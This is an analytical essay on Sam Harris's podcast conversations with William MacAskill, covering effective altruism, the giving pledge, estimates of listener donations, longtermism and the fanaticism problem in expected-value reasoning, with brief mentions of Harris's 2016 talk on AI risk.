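# Sam Harris's conversations with William MacAskill on the Making Sense podcast, 2016 to 2026

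## The first conversation, 2016: effective altruism and the case for giving

Between August 2016 and March 2026, the American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris recorded five episodes of the podcast *Making Sense* with the philosopher William MacAskill. The episodes are about effective altruism, which is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and the movement around that project. Artificial intelligence was one of several topics in 2016 and took up about half of the conversation in 2026.

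Harris, born in 1967, studied philosophy at Stanford and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at UCLA. He has written books attacking religion and the belief in free will. His rejection of free will bears on charity because he holds that nobody creates the talents, parents or upbringing that make them rich.

MacAskill grew up in Glasgow, studied at Cambridge, Princeton and Oxford, and joined Oxford's philosophy faculty at 28. Before the first episode, he had published *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism, and co-founded three nonprofits: Giving What We Can, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to an 80,000 Hours interview, he has more recently been a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.

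The podcast went by the name *Waking Up* in 2016. Harris later renamed it, and Waking Up is now the name of his meditation app. The show carries no advertising and lives on subscriptions, so people who do not pay often hear only the opening part of an episode. Access to the five conversations varies:

- Episode 44, 29 August 2016: *Being Good and Doing Good* (2016). The full recording is in the Waking Up app, for subscribers and people on a trial.
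- Episode 228, 14 December 2020: *Doing Good* (2020). Harris made this one for the app and then put it outside the paywall, and a transcript is public.
- Episode 292, 14 August 2022: *How Much Does the Future Matter?* Making Sense (2022) keeps the full episode for subscribers.
- Episode 361, 1 April 2024: *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024). The public listing runs to 1 hour 25 minutes.
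- Episode 467, 30 March 2026: *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026). The public part lasts 30 minutes and breaks off during a discussion of pandemics.

### The pledge and the movement in 2016

Effective altruism rests as much on an empirical claim as on a moral one. The empirical claim is that some ways of helping do far more good than others for the same money. On Making Sense in 2026, MacAskill said that about $5,000 given to the best health charities saves a child's life in a poor country. He compared this with the United States, where providing a year of life costs roughly $50,000 even at a good price, so the same sum buys about one extra month. If ratios like this are anywhere near right, a donor's choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift.

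MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, set up Giving What We Can to act on this. Its 10% Pledge is a public commitment to give at least 10% of one's pre-tax income to highly effective charities every year for life. The organisation reached 2,000 members in September 2016, according to the *EA Newsletter* (2016). Harris took the pledge in 2020.

Global poverty was the movement's first concern, but by 2016 it was also working on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Possible sources include nuclear war and, more recently, engineered pandemics and AI beyond human control. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* lists among the year's work a report for the Finnish foreign ministry on the diplomacy of existential risks, with more than 50 collaborators. Concern for the far future later became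 known as longtermism, which the 2022 episode discusses.

### The drowning child and the burning house

MacAskill came to all this through Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who in 1972 asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will ruin your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you must do it anyway. Singer's argument then goes roughly as follows:

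Premise 1: If a person can prevent something very bad at a small cost to themselves, they ought to do so.

Premise 2: A person in a rich country can prevent deaths in poor countries at a small cost, by giving money.

Premise 3: Distance does not weaken the duty, and neither does the presence of other people who could help.

Conclusion: People in rich countries ought to give.

The conclusion is more demanding than it looks. After one rescue there is another child in another pond, and the next gift also costs the donor little compared with a life. The premises therefore require the donor to keep giving until it begins to hurt badly. MacAskill has described the argument as requiring people to give away most of their income.

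One common reply is that people who earned their money owe nobody anything. MacAskill answered it in the 2020 conversation using the same pond example. Even if the passer-by is entirely self-made and bought the suit with honest wages, that seems to have no bearing on whether to let the child drown.

In episode 44 MacAskill offered a different picture, which Harris recalled in 2020 as a distinction between obligation and opportunity. They then went through it again. If you saw a building on fire with a girl at the window, kicked the door down and carried her out, you would remember that day with pride for the rest of your life. Harris put it among the five most satisfying experiences anyone could have. If you then saved someone from drowning the next week, and a month later revived a person whose heart had stopped, you would think your life extraordinary. MacAskill argued that an ordinary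 earner in a rich country can do as much every year by giving to the right charities.

The main gain from presenting giving as an opportunity rather than a duty is motivation. MacAskill's own history suggests that the argument from duty motivates weakly. Singer's reasoning moved him very much, but by his own account he did little about it for years, until he met Ord, who was already planning to give away most of his income. This is also some evidence that company matters more than either picture. The burning house also suits a 10% pledge better, because someone who sees giving as an opportunity can decide how much to give and be glad of the result, whereas on Singer's premises a donor who stops at 10% has stopped too early.

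But the burning house does not answer Singer, because a person may decline an opportunity without doing anything wrong. We still need to know whether a rich person who gives nothing is like someone who passes up a chance of heroism or like someone who leaves a child in the pond. Harris seemed to accept both views in 2020. He thought opportunity was the better framing for the whole project, but he also said that anyone who let the child drown for the sake of their shoes would be "a moral monster". Both statements can be true only if giving is still an obligation. In that case the burning house is advice about how to think of a duty. It adds nothing to what Singer said about the size of that duty, and the figure of 10% doesn't follow from either story.

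Another problem with the analogy is that we admire the rescuer partly for courage, which a bank transfer doesn't require. The rescuer also sees the girl, while the donor never learns which child lived. If giving is supposed to feel like a rescue, it will feel most like one when the beneficiary is near and visible, but effective altruists think giving to such people often does less good per dollar. The donor therefore has to take satisfaction in a statistic, and many people don't manage to.

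Both pictures assume that the help arrives, which is the premise economists have challenged most strongly. Harris returned to it in *The Philosophy of Good and Evil* (2025), a conversation with David Edmonds, who wrote a book on Singer's pond. They also discussed Angus Deaton's critique of foreign aid and the case against thought experiments in general. MacAskill said on Making Sense in 2026 that much aid is ineffective and some of it harmful, but that randomised trials show the best global health programmes save lives. He added that Bill Easterly, a leading sceptic of aid, exempts global health from the criticism. This is a good defence of giving to a short list of charities, but it does not justify giving in general, and MacAskill does not claim that it does.

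### Moral illusions

*Will MacAskill on the Waking Up podcast with Sam Harris* (MacAskill, 2016) lists "moral illusions" among the topics of episode 44. The term is an analogy with optical illusions, in which two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. A moral illusion is an intuition that still feels compelling even though, on reflection, it doesn't correspond to anything that matters.

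We feel more strongly about the child in the pond than about a child on another continent, yet hardly anyone would argue that a life loses value with distance. Harris said in 2020 that people learn to act as though those far away, "both in space and in time", matter less. MacAskill's explanation was that our moral instincts do not fit our circumstances. Rich countries have reached incomes a hundred times those of the world's poorest people, and gained the means to help strangers on the other side of the world, only in the last few hundred years, and our instincts do not reflect how much one donor can now do.

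Whole societies can make the same sort of error. In his opening talk at the movement's 2016 conference, which the *EA Newsletter* summarised that October, MacAskill observed that Aristotle spent a lifetime on ethics, yet it never occurred to him that keeping slaves might be wrong. Presumably we have blind spots too. MacAskill called the great moral problem that nobody has yet noticed "Cause X", and suggested that finding it might be one of the movement's major contributions.

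The argument uses one intuition to discredit another. If our feelings about distant strangers are unreliable, our feelings about the pond may be too, since the vividness of the drowning child could be what misleads us. The best answer is probably to ask which differences between the two cases a person would still defend once they were pointed out. Distance in itself is hard to defend. Other differences are easier to defend, because the passer-by is the only person who can help and can see that the help works, while the donor is one of millions and relies on somebody else's report. So the illusion, if it is one, may explain only part of the gap between the two reactions.

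### What the first episode contained on AI

No transcript of the episode's second hour is public, and the evidence on AI is only a few lines long. The *EA Newsletter*, sent less than six weeks after the episode, lists artificial intelligence, open borders and the practical effects of philosophy among the topics discussed. Waking Up's *Being Good and Doing Good* mentions existential risk but not AI. AI most likely came up as an example of an existential risk. Neither description covers how long the two spent on it or what either of them thought.

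MacAskill's later recollections are consistent with AI having played a minor role in the conversation. On Making Sense in 2026, looking back to the time of his first appearance, he grouped AI with pandemic preparedness among the "more speculative areas". In 2012 and 2013 he attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which did much to make AI risk a serious subject. He told 80,000 Hours that the seminars had seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much impact, and he now says he was wrong. But he had already discussed AI's implications publicly in *Will MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Y Combinator, and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Ferriss that Harris knew.

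Harris's views at the time are much better documented. In June 2016, two months before the episode came out, he gave a TED talk on the dangers of AI, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The talk rests on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable, and humans are nowhere near the upper limit of possible intelligence. If all three hold, he argued, machines will eventually surpass us, and the speed of progress affects only when. Harris worried about a machine so competent that a slight difference between its goals and ours would be enough to destroy us. He compared this to how we treat ants, which we do not hate but wipe out when we want to put up a building.

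Researchers at the time often said that all this lay 50 or 100 years off. Harris granted the figure for the sake of argument but called it a "total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build such a machine safely. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that if an alien civilisation told us it would arrive in 50 years, we would not ignore the message.

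This argument works as a reply to complacency, but it proves less about what to do first. If the danger is 50 years away, the choice depends a good deal on whether work done now will still be useful by then, and whether a donor might do better to save lives today and leave the machines to people who will know more about them. The talk moves rather quickly from "not irrelevant" to "urgent", which is a stronger claim.

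Still, the talk and the pond argument have the same structure. Singer argues that distance in space does not excuse inaction, and Harris argued the same about distance in time. Harris also described a failure of feeling much like a moral illusion. He said that famine frightens people while death by science fiction entertains them, and admitted that he could not summon the right emotion himself. But the two cases differed greatly in what a listener could do next. Harris told the TED audience that he had no solution beyond more people thinking about the problem and something like a Manhattan Project to make AI safe, whereas a listener concerned about malaria could give to a charity that fought it at a known cost.

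### The malaria gift

*CEA update, September 2016* (2016) reports more than 350,000 listens for the episode, and by the end of the year the Centre for Effective Altruism put downloads above 400,000. Giving What We Can gained 106 members that September, nearly double its recent monthly average. *CEA Update* (2016) traces only four of them to Harris's podcast. That is a small number compared with 350,000 listens, even though it is probably an undercount. The Centre's figures appear to credit whichever link a person clicked last, so a listener who later looked up the website would be credited to the website rather than the podcast.

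The clearest result was Harris's decision to support the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell ranked the foundation first at the time but had also just published new concerns about its transparency and monitoring.

Accounts of the sum differ. The *EA Newsletter* reported that Harris agreed at the end of the episode to give the first $3,500 raised from *every podcast*. *The most successful EA podcast of all time* (Gertler, 2021) gives the sum as $3,500 *a month* from the podcast's proceeds. Harris released 184 numbered episodes between the first conversation and the second, or about 3.6 a month, so a gift per episode would have come to about $150,000 a year, compared with $42,000 for a monthly gift. The newsletter is much closer to the event, but Harris said in 2020 that the first conversation with MacAskill had persuaded him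 to give to the foundation "each month" through GiveWell. A monthly gift is therefore the better supported account of what he did, though his remark does not confirm the amount and he may have promised more on air.

Harris occasionally mentioned the gift on the podcast, and some listeners copied it. He reported that by December 2020 GiveWell had received over $500,000 from them and expected as much again in the following year from recurring donations. At $3,500 a month, his own gifts would have totaled about $180,000 by then, a little over a third of what his audience had given.

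## The 2020 conversation, Harris's pledge and its effect on listeners

Harris had already taken the 10% Pledge when episode 228 came out on 14 December 2020. He took it that September, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. He also joined Founders Pledge, a similar scheme for entrepreneurs, which he said amounts to the same thing. His meditation company, Waking Up, promised at least 10% of its profits. It was one of the first four companies to sign Giving What We Can's pledge for companies, which the charity announced on 23 October 2020.

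Harris took the pledge before the episode was released, although Gertler dates it afterwards. Harris says in the introduction that he has taken it, and during the conversation, which they had recorded earlier for the app, MacAskill says how pleased he is about it.

In the same introduction, Harris reported that hundreds of people had already pledged and given the podcast or the app as their reason. They did so before the public release of episode 228, so that release cannot have prompted their pledges. They may have heard the 2016 conversation, an episode with Ord, the lessons in the app or Harris's announcement of his own pledges.

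Waking Up's pledge has involved a good deal of money. In its *100 Days of Giving*, the company let one randomly chosen member a day direct $10,000 to one of ten vetted charities, for a total of $1 million. *Waking Up Foundation*, an entry in Granted AI's directory of grantmakers, lists $4.9 million in giving over 29 grants, though such directories can be incomplete. Most companies that pledge give far less. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that the 15 companies with usable survey answers gave an average of $24,000 a year.

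### MacAskill's case in 2020

When MacAskill and his colleagues asked people how much better the best charities are than typical ones, the usual guess was about 50% better. MacAskill estimated that they are hundreds or thousands of times better. For the same money, he said, bed nets save hundreds of times as many lives as cancer treatment, and campaigns against factory farming help thousands of times as many animals as pet shelters do.

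The beer comparison works only if both shops sell the same thing. Saving lives with nets and saving them with cancer treatment are fairly similar goods, but sparing a hen from a cage and housing a stray dog are different ones, and somebody has to decide how they compare. MacAskill also said that man-made risks such as engineered pandemics are plausibly a thousand times greater than natural ones such as asteroids. He was comparing the size of the risks, not how much a dollar would reduce each, and a very large risk may be very hard to reduce. Still, if some charities did even ten times as much good per dollar as others, careless giving would be a serious waste.

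Their example of a charity whose story was better than its results was the PlayPump, a children's roundabout that pumped water from the ground. It won a World Bank award and celebrity support, but nobody had asked the villages whether they wanted one. It sometimes replaced hand pumps that were cheaper and worked better. An ordinary roundabout spins freely after a push, but this one needed constant pushing to lift water, so the children tired of it and elderly women ended up pushing it. One journalist estimated that children would have to play for 25 hours a day to supply a village.

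MacAskill's explanation for such failures is more persuasive than his ratios. In business, the people who pay for a product also use it, so a bad product eventually stops selling. But donors pay for something other people receive, so a charity can keep raising money for years whether or not it helps anyone. If that is right, we should expect very bad charities to survive alongside very good ones.

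Harris admitted that malaria and bed nets do not excite him, and he had noticed that the pleasure of giving is only loosely connected to the results. So he made the decision once and automated the payments, which MacAskill compared to paying into a pension. MacAskill also described the malaria gift as $3,500 for every podcast Harris produced, and Harris did not correct him. This supports the *EA Newsletter*'s account over the figure of $3,500 a month, though Harris may have paid monthly, with the amount depending on the number of episodes. In that case he would have given around $640,000 by the end of 2020, more than the roughly $500,000 that GiveWell had received from his listeners.

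The 10% figure is a compromise. Ord first considered asking people to cap their own income and give away everything above the cap, but very few would have joined. A 1% pledge would have changed little, since people in Britain already give about 0.7% of their income and Americans about 2%. Ten per cent also matches the religious tradition of tithing. Harris pointed out that it may never feel like the right amount, because people on modest incomes think they will give once they are rich, while rich people see that 10% would mean giving millions of dollars.

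MacAskill replied to the first group that they probably are rich. A single person earning $66,000 was in the top 1% of incomes worldwide and would still be there after giving away a tenth. Anyone who finds 10% too much at first could instead promise half of every future raise. Their gifts would reach a tenth of their income once it had grown by only 25%, and their standard of living would never fall.

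MacAskill thought these choices matter far more than ethical shopping. He estimated that his favourite climate charity prevented a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for about a dollar. An American who gave up meat, flying and driving might cut their emissions from 16 tonnes a year to six. By his estimate, a $10 donation would prevent the same amount. (MacAskill said $6, apparently confusing the tonnes that remained with the tonnes saved.) He did not think the same reasoning excuses eating factory-farmed chicken. A large enough donation to climate work can leave nobody worse off, but a donation that helps other chickens does nothing for the one that suffered.

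Both men rejected the tradition that the best giving is anonymous. A public promise is harder to break, and it may persuade others. MacAskill argued that a donor who convinces one other person to give as much has doubled their impact. This holds only if the second person would not have given anyway, and if nobody else claims credit for persuading them. MacAskill also noted that Singer had argued for giving for almost four decades with little uptake, and suspected that appeals to guilt were the reason.

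### Harris's objections

Harris's first challenge was about homelessness in San Francisco. He suspected that a homeless person there with an addiction and a mental illness might suffer as badly as anyone on earth, because so much suffering comes from comparison with the people around us. Counting deaths prevented per dollar would miss this. MacAskill largely agreed about the suffering but said that the difference was the cost of relieving it. Preventing months of malaria costs a few dollars, while he had heard that the Bay Area spends about $50,000 per homeless person, which suggests that a lack of money isn't the problem there.

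This shows that more spending of the same kind would probably do little, but it does not rule out a cheap solution. As an example of a cause in a rich country that had rivalled the best work in poor ones, MacAskill gave American criminal justice reform, where the foundation Open Philanthropy had looked for changes in legislation. Something similar might exist for homelessness, though MacAskill said he did not know enough about the subject to say what was blocking progress.

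Harris then widened the objection by comparing civilisation to a "fancy lifeboat" surrounded by drowning people. The boat has a bar and a good internet connection, and we spend some of our resources on those things instead of on pulling people in. Singer's argument seems to imply that nobody should fund the Metropolitan Museum of Art until every drowning child has been rescued. Harris was not sure he could defeat that argument, but he thought there was also a case for improving the boat, since a richer and more inventive civilisation would produce better tools for rescue.

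MacAskill agreed that indirect effects matter but said that anyone who cares about them should aim at them directly. He said he would be surprised if working on homelessness in the Bay Area turned out to be the best way to secure humanity's long-run progress. They later agreed on other examples. Harris had invested in Memphis Meats, a company growing meat from animal cells, and MacAskill thought such research was plausibly the best way to reduce animal suffering. He said much the same about clean energy and climate change.

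The agreement covers only half of what Harris had said. If improving the boat means more people are eventually rescued, Singer can accept it, and the dispute is about which investments achieve that. But Harris also said that we are right to want beautiful cities and art, and that having such a civilisation is intrinsically good. That would be a real disagreement with Singer, because it would allow some lives to be lost for the sake of something else. Neither man pressed the point or justified the bar.

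A smaller worry was about less effective gifts. During the pandemic Harris heard a radio-style profile of a couple with a failing restaurant and an autistic child, and sent them money. He knew the same sum would have done more good if spent on bed nets. He called such gifts a "guilty pleasure" and did not count them toward his 10%, but he also thought they strengthened his general wish to give.

MacAskill agreed. He recalled that a woman had asked him for a moment's help while he was out running in Oakland, and he had ended up spending two hours of his working day moving her couch down the street. He did not regret it. He said that nobody can live as a cold maximiser of utility, and that people who enjoy helping those in front of them may find it easier to keep helping those they will never meet. This defends local kindness by its effect on other giving. Harris seemed to want closeness to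 count for its own sake as well, which is hard to reconcile with treating our partiality towards people nearby as a moral illusion. The pledge avoids this problem in practice because it commits 10% of a person's income and leaves them free to use the rest as they choose.

Harris was most insistent about wealth, and thought MacAskill's way of living could put rich people off. MacAskill gave away everything he earned above about £27,000 a year after tax, a little over half his income. Bill Gates lives in luxury and has given away tens of billions, and Harris guessed that a Gates living on $50,000 a year would have made less money and inspired fewer billionaires. He wanted a rule that used the desire to be rich to encourage giving. For example, someone earning $10 million might give 10%, plus a percentage point for each further million earned.

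The rule does not do what Harris wanted, because above $50 million, every extra million earned leaves the donor with less. A person who earns m million dollars and gives away m% keeps m × (1 − m/100) million. That is $9 million on an income of $10 million and $25 million on an income of $50 million, but only $9 million on an income of $90 million. For the highest incomes, Harris in effect replaced the rule with a fixed amount to live on. He imagined someone who makes $100 million, keeps $9 million and finds it thrilling to give away the rest. MacAskill compared the problem to optimal taxation, except that donors tax themselves, and said that a top rate of 100% removes the financial reason to earn more. Entrepreneurs who were earning to give (choosing well-paid work in order to donate much of the income) commonly settled on 50%.

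MacAskill did not ask anyone to copy his arrangement. He said that his tastes are cheap and that his ideal day involves a couch, tea and some new research. He thought the movement could use both kinds of example, and he acknowledged that Harris might be right about the message he was sending.

### Longtermism and AI

The discussion of the lifeboat led to longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill said that a person whose life you save may go on to have children, invent something or emit carbon dioxide, and that the consequences continue indefinitely. These later effects are much harder to predict than the immediate effect of the rescue, but may be far larger. He described longtermism more strongly than usual, as the idea that the long-run impact of our actions is the most important thing about them.

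MacAskill named nuclear war, a man-made pandemic and a permanent global totalitarian regime as things to prevent. AI was not on this list, but it came up elsewhere among the movement's areas of work, once as a possible cause of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes permanently dominant and moral progress stops. MacAskill also said that work on AI lacked capable people more than money. Harris mentioned AI when he imagined a 22nd century of unlimited wealth, provided we have "solved the AI alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. They said much less about AI than about egg farming, and neither explained why AI might be dangerous, although Harris had given a TED talk on the subject four years earlier.

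### How many listeners pledged

Gertler reported in July 2021 Giving What We Can's estimate that more than 600 people had taken the 10% Pledge partly because of the two episodes with MacAskill. About 600 more had signed up for Try Giving, a trial version with a lower minimum. These numbers are large for an organisation that had reached 5,000 members only the previous September, according to its *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

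The estimate relies on a question in the sign-up survey about where people had heard of the organisation. About 800 people ticked "podcast". Of the 123 who said which one, 107, or 87%, named Harris. Applying the same rate to the nearly 700 who gave no name adds about 600, for a total of roughly 700. About 500 more had mentioned Harris before October 2020, when the form first offered podcasts as an option. That brings the total to about 1,200, which is also the sum of the full pledges and the trials, so the survey numbers probably include both.

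The weak step is the extrapolation to people who named no podcast. Keen fans may be more likely to write down a podcast's name, and Harris has keen fans. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of people involved in effective altruism, provides a rough check. Of those who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of the movement from a podcast, and respondents who gave details credited Harris in 59% of these cases. If that rate also applies to the people who named no podcast, the total falls from 700 to about 500, which would still be remarkable. Tim Ferriss, who has a larger audience and also interviewed MacAskill, accounted for eight referrals, although the form did not ask the question until more than a year after that interview.

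The survey percentages also imply that Harris introduced about 9% of the people who joined the movement in 2020. Most of that year had passed before episode 228 came out, so much of this must come from his earlier episodes and announcements. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, commented under Gertler's post that Harris seemed to have brought in more than twice as many people as *Doing Good Better*. He warned against taking this at face value, because people leave over time and a survey taken in 2020 includes a larger share of those who joined recently.

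On Making Sense in 2026, MacAskill reported 1,200 10% Pledges from people who follow the podcast and more than $30 million in donations, which he equated with thousands of lives saved. The number of pledges is twice the 2021 estimate. It also equals the earlier total for pledges and trials together, so it may be the old figure with the trials counted as full pledges. But another 600 pledges in five years would not be surprising, and MacAskill specified that he meant 10% Pledges.

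### What the referrals cannot show

A sign-up form records where people heard about the pledge, but not what they would have done otherwise, and people ticked 1.8 sources on average. Whitfield asked pledgers what they would have given if they had never come across Giving What We Can, and assumed that the organisation had half as much influence on those who did not answer. On this basis, Whitfield estimated that the organisation had caused about 33% of pledge donations, but only about 14% among the largest donors. These figures rest on people's guesses about what they would have done, but they suggest that most of the money would have gone to charity anyway.

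Many pledgers also stop recording donations. In Whitfield's model, the share who record any donation t years after pledging is 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t, which starts at 59% and falls to 44% after one year and about 29% after five. Members do not have to report their giving, so some may be keeping the pledge without recording it, but surveys of pledgers who record nothing found no real evidence that most of them donate. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out even faster than in Whitfield's model, though those who stay give more over time.

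The $30 million works out at $25,000 per pledge. Pledgers who record donations give about $8,500 a year on average, so with Whitfield's dropout rates a typical pledge produces about $17,000 in its first five years, or nearly $20,000 with an allowance for unrecorded gifts. That is close enough to $25,000 to suggest that MacAskill was counting everything these listeners gave, not only what they gave because of the podcast. At $5,000 a life, $30 million would save 6,000 people if all of it went to the best health charities. If we count only the third that Giving What We Can typically causes, and only the 77% that Whitfield classed as going to highly effective charities, about $7.6 million remains. That is enough to save some 1,500 lives, a very large effect for a few hours of conversation. The calculation is rough, since Harris's listeners may differ from other pledgers and the podcast's influence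 is not the same as the organisation's.

Future donations may matter more than those already made. Giving What We Can expects the average new pledger to give about $100,000 over a lifetime, and it counts $15,000 of that as effective giving that would not otherwise have happened. It credits $10,000 of the $15,000 to whoever persuaded the person to pledge. By that measure, the podcast would be credited with about $12 million for 1,200 pledges, though most of that money still depends on people continuing to give.

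It is least clear where the listeners' money goes, because members choose their own charities. The University of Oxford listed $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, $14.7 million to two funds that mostly support global health, and smaller sums to deworming and cash transfers. Together these make up only about an eighth of the more than $250 million that members had given by then. After a single episode, Harris and his listeners also gave $150,000 to a programme of college education in prisons, which is outside the movement's usual causes. A pledge counts the same whether the listener funds bed nets or AI safety research, so the pledge totals don't show whether anyone came away more worried about existential risk.

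## The 2022 conversation on What We Owe the Future

Longtermism, one topic among many in the 2020 conversation, was the main subject of the third. Making Sense's *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022) came out two days before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which defends longtermism. The show's listing gives the topics in order, and Summify's *How Much Does the Future Matter?*, a machine-written summary, adds details that may be wrong. MacAskill's long interviews about the book that summer are a more reliable source for his arguments.

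### The book's argument

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the core of his case is very simple. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

Premise 1: Future people matter morally.

Premise 2: There may be enormous numbers of them.

Premise 3: We can affect whether they exist and how well their lives go.

Conclusion: Making the long-run future go well is a key moral priority of our time.

This conclusion is weaker than the version he gave Harris in 2020. MacAskill now called the claim that the long run matters most "strong longtermism" and said he was less happy to defend it in public. He thought the difference hardly mattered yet. He guessed that society spends about 0.1% of its resources on protecting the long-term future, and he would be delighted with 1%.

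MacAskill defends the first premise as common sense. If a hiker drops glass on a trail and knows that somebody will cut themselves on it in 100 years, the delay is no reason to leave it there. The second premise depends on how long humanity lasts. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and if we survive as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so the number could be far larger.

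The third premise matters most. The other two have no practical consequences if our influence fades within a century or two, so someone can accept them and still do nothing. MacAskill was once in roughly this position. When Ord first told him about existential risks in 2009, he thought the idea was "totally crackpot". He changed his mind over several years, partly because the proposals became more concrete. By 2022 he could point to a type of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in a room, and to screening wastewater for unknown viruses.

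MacAskill sees two main ways to make a lasting difference: helping humanity survive, and improving the values that guide later generations. Each faces a different objection. Extinction is permanent, but most of the people who would benefit from preventing it would otherwise never exist, and it is not obvious that anyone loses by never being born. MacAskill replies that creating a life of pure torture would clearly be bad, so creating a wonderful life should be good by the same reasoning. A critic can answer that the tortured person exists and suffers, whereas if the wonderful life is never created, nobody exists to miss it.

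MacAskill says longtermism does not need this premise, since we can also improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. That is true, but the argument then relies on changing values, and it is much harder to show that a change in values today will still matter in a million years.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described the problem as a lack of feedback. A doctor finds out whether the patient recovered, but people who try to improve the distant future will be dead long before anyone knows whether they succeeded, so they can't learn from their mistakes and may do as much harm as good. MacAskill called this a great objection. He replied that it applies to everything, since even bed nets have consequences that run on for thousands of years, and nobody gets feedback on those either. He added that people who reason carefully about a goal usually make it more likely.

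The first reply is weaker than it seems. If we have no idea whether the distant effects of anything are good or bad, we can still choose bed nets for the effects we can measure, but we have no reason to choose a project whose whole value lies in the distant future. So MacAskill needs the second reply, but he gave a good counterexample to it himself. John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians wanted Britain to keep coal in the ground so that future generations would have energy. They were thoughtful and cared about posterity, but they badly underestimated the reserves. Had they succeeded, they might have slowed the Industrial Revolution and left us poorer.

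MacAskill is most troubled by the argument from this sort of error, which is one reason he also favours actions that look good from many points of view, such as developing clean energy. Clean energy reduces deaths from air pollution, slows climate change, and leaves coal for a society that has to rebuild after a catastrophe. The last of these benefits is close to Mill's original reason.

### The fanaticism problem

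Early in the episode, Harris and MacAskill discussed criticism of effective altruism. According to Summify, this included a *Wall Street Journal* article that Harris thought had little substance, and the view that economic growth through markets is the main way to do good. MacAskill apparently replied that markets fail when some costs fall on outsiders. Fossil fuel pollution is a clear example, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it kills about three and a half million people a year.

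They then turned to a harder problem, which concerns expected value. To find the expected value of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Consider two options:

- Save 100 lives for certain. The expected value is 100 lives.
- Take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^15 lives. The expected value is 10^-12 × 10^15 = 1,000 lives.

The gamble has ten times the expected value, although it will almost certainly save nobody. This is the fanaticism problem. Lowering the gamble's chance of success doesn't solve it, because we can always increase the number of lives it might save. In the version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe the stranger.

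One response is a bounded value function, which puts a ceiling on how much value any outcome can have. For example, let the value of saving n lives be B × (1 − e^(−n/B)), with a ceiling B of one trillion. When n is small, this is almost exactly n, so saving 100 lives is still worth about 100. But saving 10^15 lives is now worth at most a trillion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so is worth at most one life, so the certain rescue is the better choice.

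The ceiling causes a problem when the numbers are large and the probabilities are not small. With the same function, saving 10^13 lives for certain beats a 99.99% chance of saving 10^15, a hundred times as many, because both outcomes are already so close to the ceiling. That seems far too cautious. Raising the ceiling to 10^15 fixes this choice, but then the original gamble is worth about 632 lives and beats saving 100 again. A low ceiling also weakens the case for longtermism, because beyond a certain point it hardly matters how many future people there are.

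According to Summify, MacAskill offered Harris either a bounded value function or a different theory of decision-making. In his other interviews, he did not claim to have a solution. He told 80,000 Hours that taking the tiny chance seems wrong, but that every theory that avoids it has another very counterintuitive result, and that philosophers can prove this formally.

MacAskill's practical answer is that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. He put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic this century at about 0.5%, which may be close to a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. People wear seatbelts even on a one-mile drive, when the chance of dying is about one in 300 million.

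That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risks as too small to matter. But 0.5% is the size of the risk, and a donor needs to know how much a donation would reduce it. MacAskill and Wiblin replied that we should judge the whole group's efforts together. If a protest movement has a 10% chance of changing a policy, it would be odd to say that the protest is worthwhile but that every protester is wrong to attend. I agree about protests, but a donor still needs some estimate of what the group can achieve.

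The economist Tyler Cowen pressed MacAskill harder in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded that July. Cowen imagined a demon who offers a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world, including its future, and a 49% chance of destroying it all. The expected value is 1.02 times what we have now, so the bet looks favourable. Cowen had already asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, about the bet, and Bankman-Fried said he would take it.

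MacAskill's intuition was to refuse. He noted that a ceiling on value would explain the refusal only if the world were close to it, which he thought hard to defend. When he said he would at least want better odds, Cowen offered 90% but proposed playing 200 times. The chance that anything survives 200 rounds is 0.9^200, or about one in 1.4 billion.

Cowen concluded that utilitarian reasoning works only at a middle scale. We can use it to judge whether rent control is a good policy, but it fails when we apply it to one person's private life or to the fate of the universe. MacAskill asked at what scale it starts to fail, since nothing seems to change in kind between a thousand lives and a billion. He preferred to attribute the problem to how expected value trades probability against value.

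MacAskill is right that Cowen needs to say where the limit is. But MacAskill's own suggestion doesn't address a single round of Cowen's bet, which involves no tiny probability, as he acknowledged. Cowen's doubts therefore apply to longtermism even if the risks are as large as MacAskill thinks.

### Caring about people who do not exist yet

Harris and MacAskill next discussed the difference between doing good and feeling good, which they had also covered in 2020, and why it is hard to care about future people. According to Summify, MacAskill's explanation was again that our moral feelings evolved in small communities. Future people are even harder to care about than people who live far away, since nobody can photograph or name them.

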